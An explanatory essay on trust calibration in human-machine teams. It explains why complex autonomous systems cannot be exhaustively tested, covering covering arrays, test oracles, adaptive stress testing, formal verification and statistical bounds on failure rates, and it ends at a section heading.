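# Why the failures of human-machine teams cannot all be tested for, and what follows for operators' trust

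## What are a human-machine team, a failure state and calibrated trust?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task and depend on each other's actions. Examples are a pilot and an autopilot, or a driver and the software that keeps the car in its lane. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, used much the same definition in 2022 for teams whose machines run on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers use a stricter definition, such as the one in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, in which people and machines must pursue shared goals, split the responsibilities, and keep coordinating and negotiating as they work. The looser definition suits questions about reliance better, because a driver can depend heavily on lane-keeping software that doesn't negotiate.

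The people in a human-machine team must repeatedly decide whether to accept the machine's output. They would decide best if they knew every circumstance in which the machine goes wrong. Test engineers look for those circumstances before the machine enters service, but if the machine is complex, they cannot find them all.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a small team of this kind. A Doppler radar, which detects moving objects by the shift in frequency of their echoes, scans the ground for targets. Software classifies what the radar detects and alerts the operator when something looks like a threat, and the operator decides what to do. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises the machine and can accept, check or override what it does.

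How well the radar performs depends on how fast the target moves. Fast vehicles stand out from the background, so if the radar misses them, something is broken and engineers can fix it. Slow vehicles are harder to detect, since wind or a strong echo from a large object can set off false alarms even when the radar works as designed. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the radar miss some real targets, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. A stationary vehicle may look just like its surroundings, in which case there may be no radar design that can detect it.

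Sparrow and colleagues list five reasons the operator might keep missing one type of threat. The radar may not detect the threat. The software may misclassify it, classify it correctly but rate it as not worth a cue, or choose the wrong way to alert the operator. Finally, the cue may appear as it should and the operator may overlook it. Several of these may be true at once.

A failure state is a combination of machine, human and surrounding conditions in which the team does not do what it should. For example, a team might cope with a truck moving slowly along a windy ridge, a threshold that somebody raised to reduce alarms, or an operator at the end of a long shift, but could fail when all three occur together. The state space is the set of all combinations of conditions that the team could be in. For all but simple machines, it is far too large to test completely.

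A machine's operating limits are the conditions under which its designers state that it should be used, such as a minimum target speed. These limits are easy to confuse with the error boundary, which is the line between the cases the machine handles correctly and those it does not. The error boundary exists whether or not anyone has located it. An operator's mental model is his or her picture of how the machine works and where its error boundary lies. The physics of a Doppler radar gives people a good idea of where to look for that boundary, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that for many autonomous systems no theory predicts which problems will be easy and which hard.

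### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the standard account of how operators cope with such machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition includes uncertainty because operators rely on trust when they cannot fully understand the machine or watch everything it does.

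Reliance is the operator's act of letting the machine's output or action stand. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The radar operator believes that the software caught most threats last month, feels confident in it, intends to follow its cues tonight, and then acts on one. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to check it. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on the machine.

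A good deal of research has gone wrong by ignoring the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. One definition they collected is the fraction of tasks in which people followed a model's correct prediction or rejected an incorrect one. That is a good measure of reliance, but it doesn't measure what people thought of the model. Attitude can change without behaviour changing much. For example, Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which information about a system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

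### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and how dependable the machine is, overall and case by case. Sparrow and colleagues show it on a plot adapted from earlier work on aviation displays. The horizontal axis is the machine's actual reliability, and the vertical axis is the reliability the operator perceives. The two are equal on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, where the operator thinks the machine is better than it is, and points below it represent under-trust, where the operator thinks it is worse. Lee and See use nearly the same plot, but with trust itself on the vertical axis. Strictly, perceived reliability is a belief and trust is an attitude built on beliefs, but perceived reliability has the advantage that one can put a number on it.

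Operators who over-trust a machine tend to over-rely on it, accepting its output when it is wrong, while those who under-trust it tend to under-rely on it, rejecting its output when it is right. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military AI, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) argue that too little trust loses time and efficiency because capable machines go unused, and that too much leads people to rely on limited or untested technology.

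A single point on the plot can hide errors in trust for particular kinds of target. In an invented example, the radar team's machine finds 78 of 80 fast-moving targets and 8 of 20 stationary ones, so its overall reliability is 86 per cent. An operator who expects it to find 86 per cent of targets is exactly on the diagonal. Yet the machine finds only 40 per cent of stationary targets, so the operator over-trusts it by 46 points for those and under-trusts it by 11.5 points for fast ones.

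Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If our operator's expectation fell only from 88 per cent for fast targets to 80 per cent for stationary ones, resolution would be low, because a large drop in capability would produce only a small drop in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the radar to detect vehicles but doubt the software that classifies them. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust would drop when the wind rose and recover when it died down.

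When an operator is deciding about the target now on the screen, the resolution and specificity of trust matter more than its overall level. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, similarly argues that calibration should track what a system can do in the conditions its users meet, and it criticizes the many studies that still ask people for one global rating of their trust.

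Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good team. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) notes conflicting results on whether calibration improves team performance. It cites one explanation, that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. For example, knowing that the radar cannot detect a camouflaged truck is of little help to an operator who cannot see the truck either.

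### The machine's own confidence

Many machines now report a confidence level with their output, which gives "calibration" a second meaning. Confidence calibration is the match between that stated confidence and how often the machine is right. If the cueing software marks a group of targets as vehicles with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in every 100 of them should be vehicles. Engineers can check this without an operator, whereas trust calibration describes a relation between a person and a machine.

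A machine's confidence can be well calibrated and still give the operator little help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is whether the stated confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose another program classifies 86 of every 100 targets correctly and attaches a confidence of 86 per cent to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator tell which 14 are wrong. On some of the study's datasets, the AI's confidence was similarly uninformative, because it was much the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

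Better confidence calibration does not reliably lead to better joint decisions either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes user studies that did not find the expected benefit, including one in which people tended to do better with confidence figures skewed up or down. This may be partly because the person often has information the machine lacks. A radar operator may have heard on the radio that a friendly convoy is due on that road, which the software's 80 per cent does not take into account. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which showing people a model's confidence helped to calibrate their trust, but that alone was not enough to improve the joint decisions.

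People can also learn to correct for a machine's poor calibration. In the experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became markedly better at interpreting an AI's stated confidence over 50 trials. They adjusted both their baseline trust and the weight they gave to the stated figure. But they had feedback to learn from, which radar operators often lack because nobody reports a vehicle that both the machine and the operator missed.

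### What testing tells the operator

Whether an operator's trust is calibrated depends on the machine's actual reliability. Test and evaluation is how people assess that reliability, by trying a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results what it can do. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to establish under what conditions a system performs well, when it is ineffective, unreliable or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. The uncertain conditions are easy to overlook, but a good test report includes them, so that readers can see where the testers do not know how the system will perform.

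Operators see very few raw test results. Instead, they get manuals, training courses and stated limits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, therefore requires testers to evaluate the instructions themselves. Testers must also assess how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it should work. The manual calls for model cards, which are short documents describing a model's capabilities and limitations. As issued, it excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, until test procedures for it mature.

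Operators need some information while they are using the system. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving one truck in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. They describe a design in which the soldier could ask the system and get an answer in ordinary language.

Publishing a machine's limits does not ensure that anyone acts on them. Sparrow and colleagues inferred from warnings in Tesla's manual that the car's radar probably had difficulty detecting stationary objects at highway speed, much like the radar in their own example. Two Teslas on autopilot still drove into stationary fire trucks while their drivers were distracted and had their hands off the wheel. Sparrow and colleagues suspect that the designers expected too much of drivers, since people are poor at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. They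 conclude that designers must build the machine around a way of working that suits human abilities, and that operators must be trained in it.

Testers can try only some of the conditions that a team will meet, so some failure states remain unknown. Manuals and training can pass on only what the testers found, so operators must guess where the error boundary runs in untested regions, usually by extrapolating from cases that went well. The machine can also change after testing. An adaptive system keeps learning in use, so its behaviour moves away from what the testers saw, and an update replaces the deployed software or model with a new version. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense describes test results for a system that learns after deployment as only a snapshot, and an operator's experience of the old behaviour becomes outdated in the same way.

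How much this argument proves is debatable. The lack of a complete list of failures does not by itself make reliance unreasonable. On Lee and See's account, trust guides people when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical, and the practical question is whether they have good grounds for that trust. It may be only difficult, rather than impossible, to find good grounds for relying on one function within stated limits, even if nobody can list every failure.

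## Why can the conditions of use not all be tested?

Suppose the testers of the radar team describe its circumstances by 20 conditions, such as the target's speed, the wind, the terrain, the detection threshold and the hours since the operator's shift began, and allow each condition only five values. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one test a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

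Faster testing makes room for few extra conditions, because each one multiplies the number of tests by five. A simulator that ran a million tests a second would finish in about three years, which might be just acceptable to a well-funded programme. If the testers then thought of ten more conditions that might matter, the same simulator would need about 30 million years. Even a thousandfold increase in speed would make room for only four more conditions in the same time.

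### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real conditions are harder to test than this, partly because wind speed and distance vary continuously instead of taking five values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that most software inputs can take a huge range of values, which testers must cut down to a few. This is safe if the machine responds in the same way to all the wind speeds in a band, but some machines do not. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the example of a system that shows a green light when some quantity is above 50 per cent and a red light otherwise, so that tiny fluctuations around 50 per cent flip the output. Unlike in this example, perhaps nobody knows where the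 jumps are in a modern AI system. Attackers exploit similar jumps by making small changes to an input that drastically change the output, and Larwood and colleagues cite work suggesting that this weakness may be unavoidable.

The order of events can also matter. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2005), Coppit, Yang and colleagues tested Galileo, a program that NASA engineers use to estimate the reliability of complex systems. Some of the systems it analyses fail only if their components break down in a particular order, so a tester who tries every combination of working and broken components will still miss some failures. Ten events can occur in more than 3.6 million different orders.

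Some failures also depend on timing. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe an error in a medical device that occurred only when four conditions held at once, one of which was that 31 days had elapsed. A tester who ran the device for four weeks would not have seen it.

Many machines also have memory, so their behavior depends on past conditions as well as current ones. Larwood and colleagues note that in some systems, repeating an input can increase the weight the system gives it. If the radar software's response depended on the present combination of conditions and the two before it, the testers would have (5²⁰)³ sequences to try, which is about 9 × 10⁴¹. Generative AI adds deliberate randomness, so one success under a combination of conditions does not guarantee another under the same combination. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to test.

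Finally, an enemy may choose the conditions. In peacetime the team may never meet a rare combination of conditions, but an enemy who discovers that the radar team misses slow trucks on windy ridges will send slow trucks along windy ridges. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, so an enemy could use one such discovery against every copy of the machine in the force.

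### Why sampling does not solve the problem

Sparrow and colleagues say a machine's state space includes its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the courses of action open to it. They conclude that any attempt to list all the states will fail, and that the state space grows even faster for machines that share responsibilities with people. They also claim that testers could never try even a representative sample of the states.

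If the number of combinations were the only reason, this last claim would be too strong. Pollsters learn a lot about a country of 300 million people by asking a thousand of them, and they would need hardly any more respondents for a country ten times as large. Testers could likewise estimate how often a machine fails from a few thousand well-chosen trials, however many combinations there are. The argument depends much more on two other points that Sparrow and colleagues make.

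Design of experiments is the standard statistical method for testing a system with several conditions. Testers try a planned selection of combinations, fit a fairly simple formula to the results, and use it to predict the results in between. If a radar detects nearly everything in still air and somewhat less in a strong wind, they predict an intermediate result for a moderate wind. This is reasonable as long as performance changes smoothly. Sparrow and colleagues argue that autonomous systems are too nonlinear for this method, because their algorithms involve feedback loops, parallel processing and components trained on data. If they are right, good results on both sides of an untested condition do not guarantee a good result under that condition.

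The other concerns the odds of each combination of conditions. A pollster has some idea of who lives in the country. Testers would need to know how often each combination will occur to draw a representative sample of the conditions a machine will meet, and Sparrow and colleagues think that for autonomous systems they probably won't, even when there is no adversary. This seems right for a new kind of machine, partly because people change their behaviour around it. Where testers do know the odds, they can use a long run of trials to put a bound on the overall failure rate, but the operator still doesn't know which cases will be failures.

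Sparrow and colleagues exempt some decision-making machines from this argument, including anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking. Anti-lock brakes decide whether to pump the brakes by comparing the reading of an easily understood sensor with a threshold. All three systems have few dimensions, and traditional testing works on them. As engineers add sensors and let the software control more of the car, exhaustive testing stops being feasible at some point, though Sparrow and colleagues don't try to say where. They also expect some near-future military systems to add so little autonomy that testers can keep up.

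### Covering arrays

One can accept this arithmetic and still argue that testers don't need to try every combination. Kuhn and colleagues observe that not every condition contributes to every failure. If a failure needs only a slow target and a strong wind, any test with both will expose it, whatever the other 18 conditions are.

A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any t conditions appears at least once. NIST gives an example for t = 2 and four conditions with two values each. The table below applies its five rows to the radar team.

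| Test | Target | Wind | Threshold | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Calm | Normal | Fresh |
| 2 | Fast | Strong | Raised | Tired |
| 3 | Slow | Calm | Raised | Tired |
| 4 | Slow | Strong | Normal | Tired |
| 5 | Slow | Strong | Raised | Fresh |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. For target and wind, test 1 has fast and calm, test 2 has fast and strong, test 3 has slow and calm, and tests 4 and 5 have slow and strong. The five tests therefore cover every pair that all 16 would cover, and no smaller set would be enough.

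But a slow target, a strong wind, a raised threshold and a tired operator never occur together in the table. If the team copes with any three of these and fails only when it meets all four, it will pass every test. NIST also gives an array of nine tests that covers every combination of three conditions, but the four don't occur together in that array either. Testers who use an array that covers every combination of t conditions can count on meeting a failure state only if it involves t conditions or fewer.

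The method becomes impressive when there are many conditions. With 20 of them, a single test contains 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four, so each test covers a great deal at once. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions and v is the number of values that each can take. The logarithm makes extra conditions cheap. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists the sizes of arrays that cover every combination of four conditions with six values each:

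| Conditions | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6,015 |
| 40 | 8,550 |
| 80 | 11,203 |
| 160 | 13,908 |

Each doubling of the number of conditions adds only about 2,600 tests. Conditions with five values need no more tests than conditions with six, so 6,015 tests are enough to cover every set of four in this section's opening example. At one test a second, they would take an hour and forty minutes.

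Raising t makes testing more expensive because it requires more tests. In lecture slides, Kuhn works through a pizza order with 184,320 possibilities. Covering every pair of choices (t = 2) takes 32 tests, every set of three takes 150, every set of four 570, every set of five 2,413 and every set of six 8,330. Extra values per condition also add to the cost, and NIST recommends keeping to fewer than about ten, which limits how finely testers can divide something like wind speed.

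### How many conditions does it take to cause a failure?

Whether a covering array is good enough depends on how many conditions real failures involve. Nobody seems to have looked beyond pairs until NIST began investigating in 1999. In one NASA application, 67 per cent of the failures each needed only one condition to trigger them. Testing all pairs would have triggered 93 per cent of the failures, and testing all sets of three 98 per cent. The other programs that Kuhn and colleagues describe showed a similar pattern, reaching 100 per cent with sets of between four and six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures involved six conditions or fewer, in thousands of failure reports.

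NIST therefore describes tests that cover all combinations of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason". Several studies have found that such tests caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. For conventional software, then, 10¹³ combinations do not necessarily make testing hopeless.

Combinatorial testing does not provide a complete list of failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that there is no guarantee of finding every defect, and *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a NIST summary of six studies, describes the evidence as not conclusive. The data also probably lean towards simple failures, because a failure is reported only if somebody notices it and works out what caused it. A failure that needed nine conditions would be rare and very hard to diagnose, so few reports would describe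 one. Researchers can compare covering arrays with exhaustive testing only where exhaustive testing is possible, which excludes the most worrying systems.

Arrays also leave a gap whatever the value of t, because they cover only the conditions that the testers wrote down. If nobody thinks to include the number of days since the device was switched on, no array will reveal the error that appears on day 31.

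It is also doubtful whether the data carry over to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, report on 7,685 expressions from the "if" and "while" statements in avionics software, which determine what the program does next. The number of conditions in these expressions has much the same distribution as the number of conditions in software faults. Faults involve few conditions because programmers write branches that involve few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that runs faulty code only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

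A neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images does not have branches of this sort. It combines thousands of pixel values at once, so the best available explanation for the NIST pattern does not apply to it. Attacks that slightly change many pixels suggest that some of its failures involve very large numbers of inputs. Covering arrays may still be useful for such a network, if it fails mostly when two or three describable conditions coincide, such as fog and a low sun. That would have to be measured, because the NIST data come from programs such as medical devices, browsers, servers and databases.

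Even if the pattern held, a test of a vision system would cover less than a test of ordinary software. In the NASA application, the values in a row of the array specify what the program receives. For a vision system, a row such as "slow truck, strong wind, dusk" describes countless images, and a system that handles one of them may still fail on another.

### Somebody has to know the right answer

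Running tests, however many, is of little use unless the testers know what the system should do with each input, because otherwise they can't tell whether it passed. Software engineers call the source of the right answer an oracle, and Kuhn and colleagues treat the lack of one as the most glaring difficulty with their method.

The easiest partial solution is to look only for crashes and other obvious breakdowns, but this would miss a radar program identifying a truck as a tree. Programmers can also build in checks on conditions that should always hold, such as a limit on a value. Kuhn and colleagues cite work on smart cards in which this approach found 80 to 90 per cent of errors. Alternatively, testers can build a mathematical model of the system and use it to calculate the expected result for each input.

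The Galileo tests show that the expected answers can also be wrong. Coppit and colleagues used bounded exhaustive testing, trying every valid input up to a certain size, on the theory that most faults will show up in some small case. They aimed to cover every system with up to six events and a couple of constraints, and ran more than 250,000 inputs. Their oracle, the source of expected answers, was a second program called Nova, which they had written directly from a formal specification and kept simple to make it easier to check. When Galileo and Nova disagreed, human experts worked out the answer by hand. The tests revealed faults in Galileo, Nova and the specification. So even within a small, fully tested region, a pass means only that the program agrees with a standard that may be wrong.

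It can be hard to say what standard a human-machine team should meet. Suppose the radar software does not cue the operator to a slow vehicle half hidden by trees. In a simulation, the testers at least know the vehicle is there, because they put it there, but whether the software should have cued the operator depends on the mission. Sparrow and colleagues make the same point about a machine's whole picture of its surroundings. Larwood and colleagues prefer to speak of "acceptable" outputs, because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output.

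### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can also use software to search for failures, rather than run most of their tests on cases that the machine handles well. One widely used method, adaptive stress testing, relies on reinforcement learning. A program called an agent controls whatever disturbs the system under test, and learns by trial and error to earn a high score by making that system fail. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), one of the method's first uses was to test software that keeps aircraft apart. Researchers have since extended it to autonomous driving and large language models.

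In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to a simulated ship with collision-avoidance software. Their agent steered two other ships and tried to cause a collision.

In the method's general form, the simulation is in some state sₜ at each step t, and the agent picks a disturbance xₜ. A model of the surroundings gives the probability of that disturbance, Pr(xₜ | sₜ). The agent looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, which is the one with the largest product Pr(x₀ | s₀) × Pr(x₁ | s₁) × ….

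The scoring steers the agent toward failures caused by likely disturbances. After each ordinary step, the agent receives log Pr(xₜ | sₜ), which is near zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for a very unlikely one. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If a run ends without a failure, the agent also loses points in proportion to how far it was from causing one, so it can learn from near misses. The agent then adjusts how it chooses disturbances and tries again.

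Sitorus and colleagues let their agent place up to five new waypoints for each ship during a run. A penalty for abrupt changes of course stood in for the probability of each disturbance, and a bonus encouraged headings that would intercept the target. Training took ten million steps, typically about five days. The trained agent caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases, and the figure ranged from 64 to 69 over five training runs.

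These numbers are not accident rates, because real ships seldom try to hit each other, and the penalty keeps the routes smooth without showing that they are likely. But the engineers get specific collisions they can replay and study, which is more than a random sample of calm voyages would have given them.

The 32 cases without a collision are harder to interpret, because an unsuccessful search may mean either that there is no failure to find or that the search was not good enough. In some of these cases, the other ships were too slow or too far away to hit anything. But in one case, the main algorithm failed to cause a collision, while a rival algorithm that did worse overall caused one by making a much larger turn.

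The researchers then changed the ship's software so that it turned to port instead of starboard to avoid a collision. The number of collisions fell from 68 to 19, but much of this apparent improvement came from using an agent that had learned to beat the old software. After the researchers retrained the agent on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of 100 cases.

Searches can also get stuck. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) examined tools that look for crashes in self-driving software. One tool, AV-Fuzzer, measured its progress by distance, so it kept returning to the same kind of near-collision. The study's own method used more varied conflicts between vehicles. It found 9, 12 and 11 different types of collision in three runs, so even this method missed at least three types in one run.

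*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that concentrating tests on the hardest tasks can miss failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows in advance where the failures are. This is sensible, but an even spread over an enormous state space is very thin, so some of the original problem remains. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* concludes more generally that stress tests do not necessarily cover all possible scenarios and so cannot guarantee how a system will perform.

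### Formal proof

Mathematical proof seems to avoid the need to test every condition separately. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair. Sitorus and colleagues define verification in a similar way, as proving that a system has some property for every input and setting in a stated range, whereas testing checks only selected inputs and settings. Software can do some of this work. Kuhn and colleagues describe a model checker as a tool that in effect explores all the states of a model of the system. If the property fails in any state, the tool produces the sequence of inputs that leads to the failure.

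Where such a proof exists, it is the best answer to untested combinations, because it covers every combination within its range. Sitorus and colleagues describe formal verification as exhaustive but harder than simulation to apply to large systems. It also requires a model of the machine, which may be unavailable because the manufacturer keeps it secret or because the machine is too complex to reason about. Better proof software may well reduce these limits.

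A proof would still depend on a specification, though. Somebody has to state the property to be proved, and may state the wrong one. When Coppit and colleagues wrote down what Galileo was supposed to do, they had to settle questions that the informal description had left open. One was what happens to a system that fails only when two parts break down in order, if both break down at the same moment. If they had answered such a question wrongly, a version of Galileo proved to meet the specification would have contained the same error.

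The proof also depends on a model of the surroundings. Suppose engineers want to prove that a ship's software never allows a collision. If other ships can move in any way, the claim is false, because a faster ship can chase and ram it. The engineers must therefore assume something about how other ships behave, and the proof does not apply if a captain behaves differently. In the radar example, they would have to describe how wind, terrain and vehicles produce echoes, and also how the operator behaves, which is harder.

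These assumptions become part of the machine's operating limits, so people need to know whether the limits are right and whether the machine is still within them. Larwood and colleagues say that how to check such limits is an open research question, and warn that it could be hard to detect when a system is reaching them.

### What "impossible" means here

Designers can sometimes list a machine's failures without testing every combination of conditions, because a good theory can let a single sentence cover billions of combinations. The radar's trouble with stationary vehicles follows from physics, so the designers can put it in the manual without testing each case. A proof can also cover many cases at once. A complete list is impossible when the machine's behaviour depends on many interacting conditions and no theory allows one test to stand for all the others like it. Sparrow and colleagues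 think this is true of complex autonomous systems, and that nobody can forecast even the size of the regions of inputs that trigger unintended behaviour.

Not every condition of use can be tested, but people can still have a good deal of assurance that a system is dependable. Armed forces already use explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million, although no one could run enough trials to confirm such a figure. Aviation and medicine also have procedures for systems that no one can test exhaustively. For autonomous systems, Sparrow and colleagues likewise recommend arguing for dependability from all the available evidence, including how the machine reaches its decisions as well as whether the mission succeeded.

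For the radar team, such an argument might combine the physics of the sensor, a covering array over the conditions within the operating limits, the results of an automated search, and a proof that the software always issues a cue after it classifies something as a threat. These could give good grounds for relying on the machine to find fast vehicles in open country, but much weaker grounds for relying on it to find slow ones in a wind.

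## What does a long run of successful tests show?

Testers who cannot try every combination of conditions can still treat their tests as a sample and estimate how often a machine fails on average. An operator cannot use this average to predict which case will fail. The lowest failure rate that testers can claim depends mainly on how many tests they run.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the radar team's machine fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a machine that fails on average once in a thousand trials, this is about 90 per cent for 100 trials, 37 per cent for 1,000 and 5 per cent for 3,000. So if the testers run 3,000 trials and see no failure, either the machine fails less than once in a thousand trials or they have seen a result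 that had at most about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

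A run of successful tests puts an upper bound on a machine's failure rate but does not estimate the rate itself. A machine that never fails would pass all 3,000 trials, but a machine that fails once in 10,000 would also pass them all about three times out of four, so the results cannot reliably distinguish the two. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or roughly one in 630.

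For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. As Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, showing that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing that it fails on no more than one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that larger size on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after the regulator had licensed it.

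Bounds of this kind are good enough for many jobs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that many programs built into equipment are small enough to test millions of times. If about 4.6 million tests all succeed, we can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. A few programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 134 million possible inputs, and a modest 32-core computer could test them all within a day. But Ashmore leaves out both faulty requirements and the interactions between software and people, and these account for much of what can go wrong in a human-machine team.

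### Failure rates too low to test

Some machines need much lower failure rates. The most often quoted target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

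In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to confirm a target like this. Their example, from NASA's Langley Research Center, is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean time to failure. Setting t to 10 and the chance to 10⁻⁹ gives μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours.

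If testers run n units side by side and replace any that fail, they will wait μr/n hours on average to see r failures. Even for a single failure (r = 1), the wait is very long:

| Units on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

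Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system handles inputs infrequently. A program that handles one input a day could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. The testers must also check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

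Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so they might hope to save time by using a reliability growth model to extrapolate from the improvement so far. The model fits a curve to the failure record as each bug is removed, and the curve is used to predict the failure rate of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. They fitted a curve in which each fix divides the failure rate by about four. A ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second has 360,000 inputs, so the target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The curve reaches that rate after 23 fixes.

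But the testers must find the 23rd bug before they can fix it. By then the program fails about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so they would wait about 340,000 years for the failure that reveals the bug. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data, which nobody could check.

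Redundancy has a similar problem. Engineers can ask separate teams to write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². Testers could confirm the one-in-a-million rates and calculate the joint failure rate from them. But in the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would imply. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Testers would therefore have to measure directly how often three particular versions fail together, which would again take thousands of years.

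### How far a clean record reaches

An operator is likely to ask how much longer a program will last if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no idea of the rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t).

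After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 is 91 per cent, of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. Testers would need to see 10⁹ hours without a failure before there was even a 50:50 chance of another 10⁹.

Few people start with no idea of how reliable a system is. A more optimistic starting belief gives a more optimistic answer, but the answer then depends almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Such an observer must essentially believe this before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini admit that how to represent ignorance is debatable, but classical statistics generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs, and the gap they describe is several factors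 of ten.

Some software has been extremely reliable in service, so the targets can sometimes be met. Littlewood and Strigini claim that nobody could know the software was that reliable before it had run for a very long time.

### What the bound assumes

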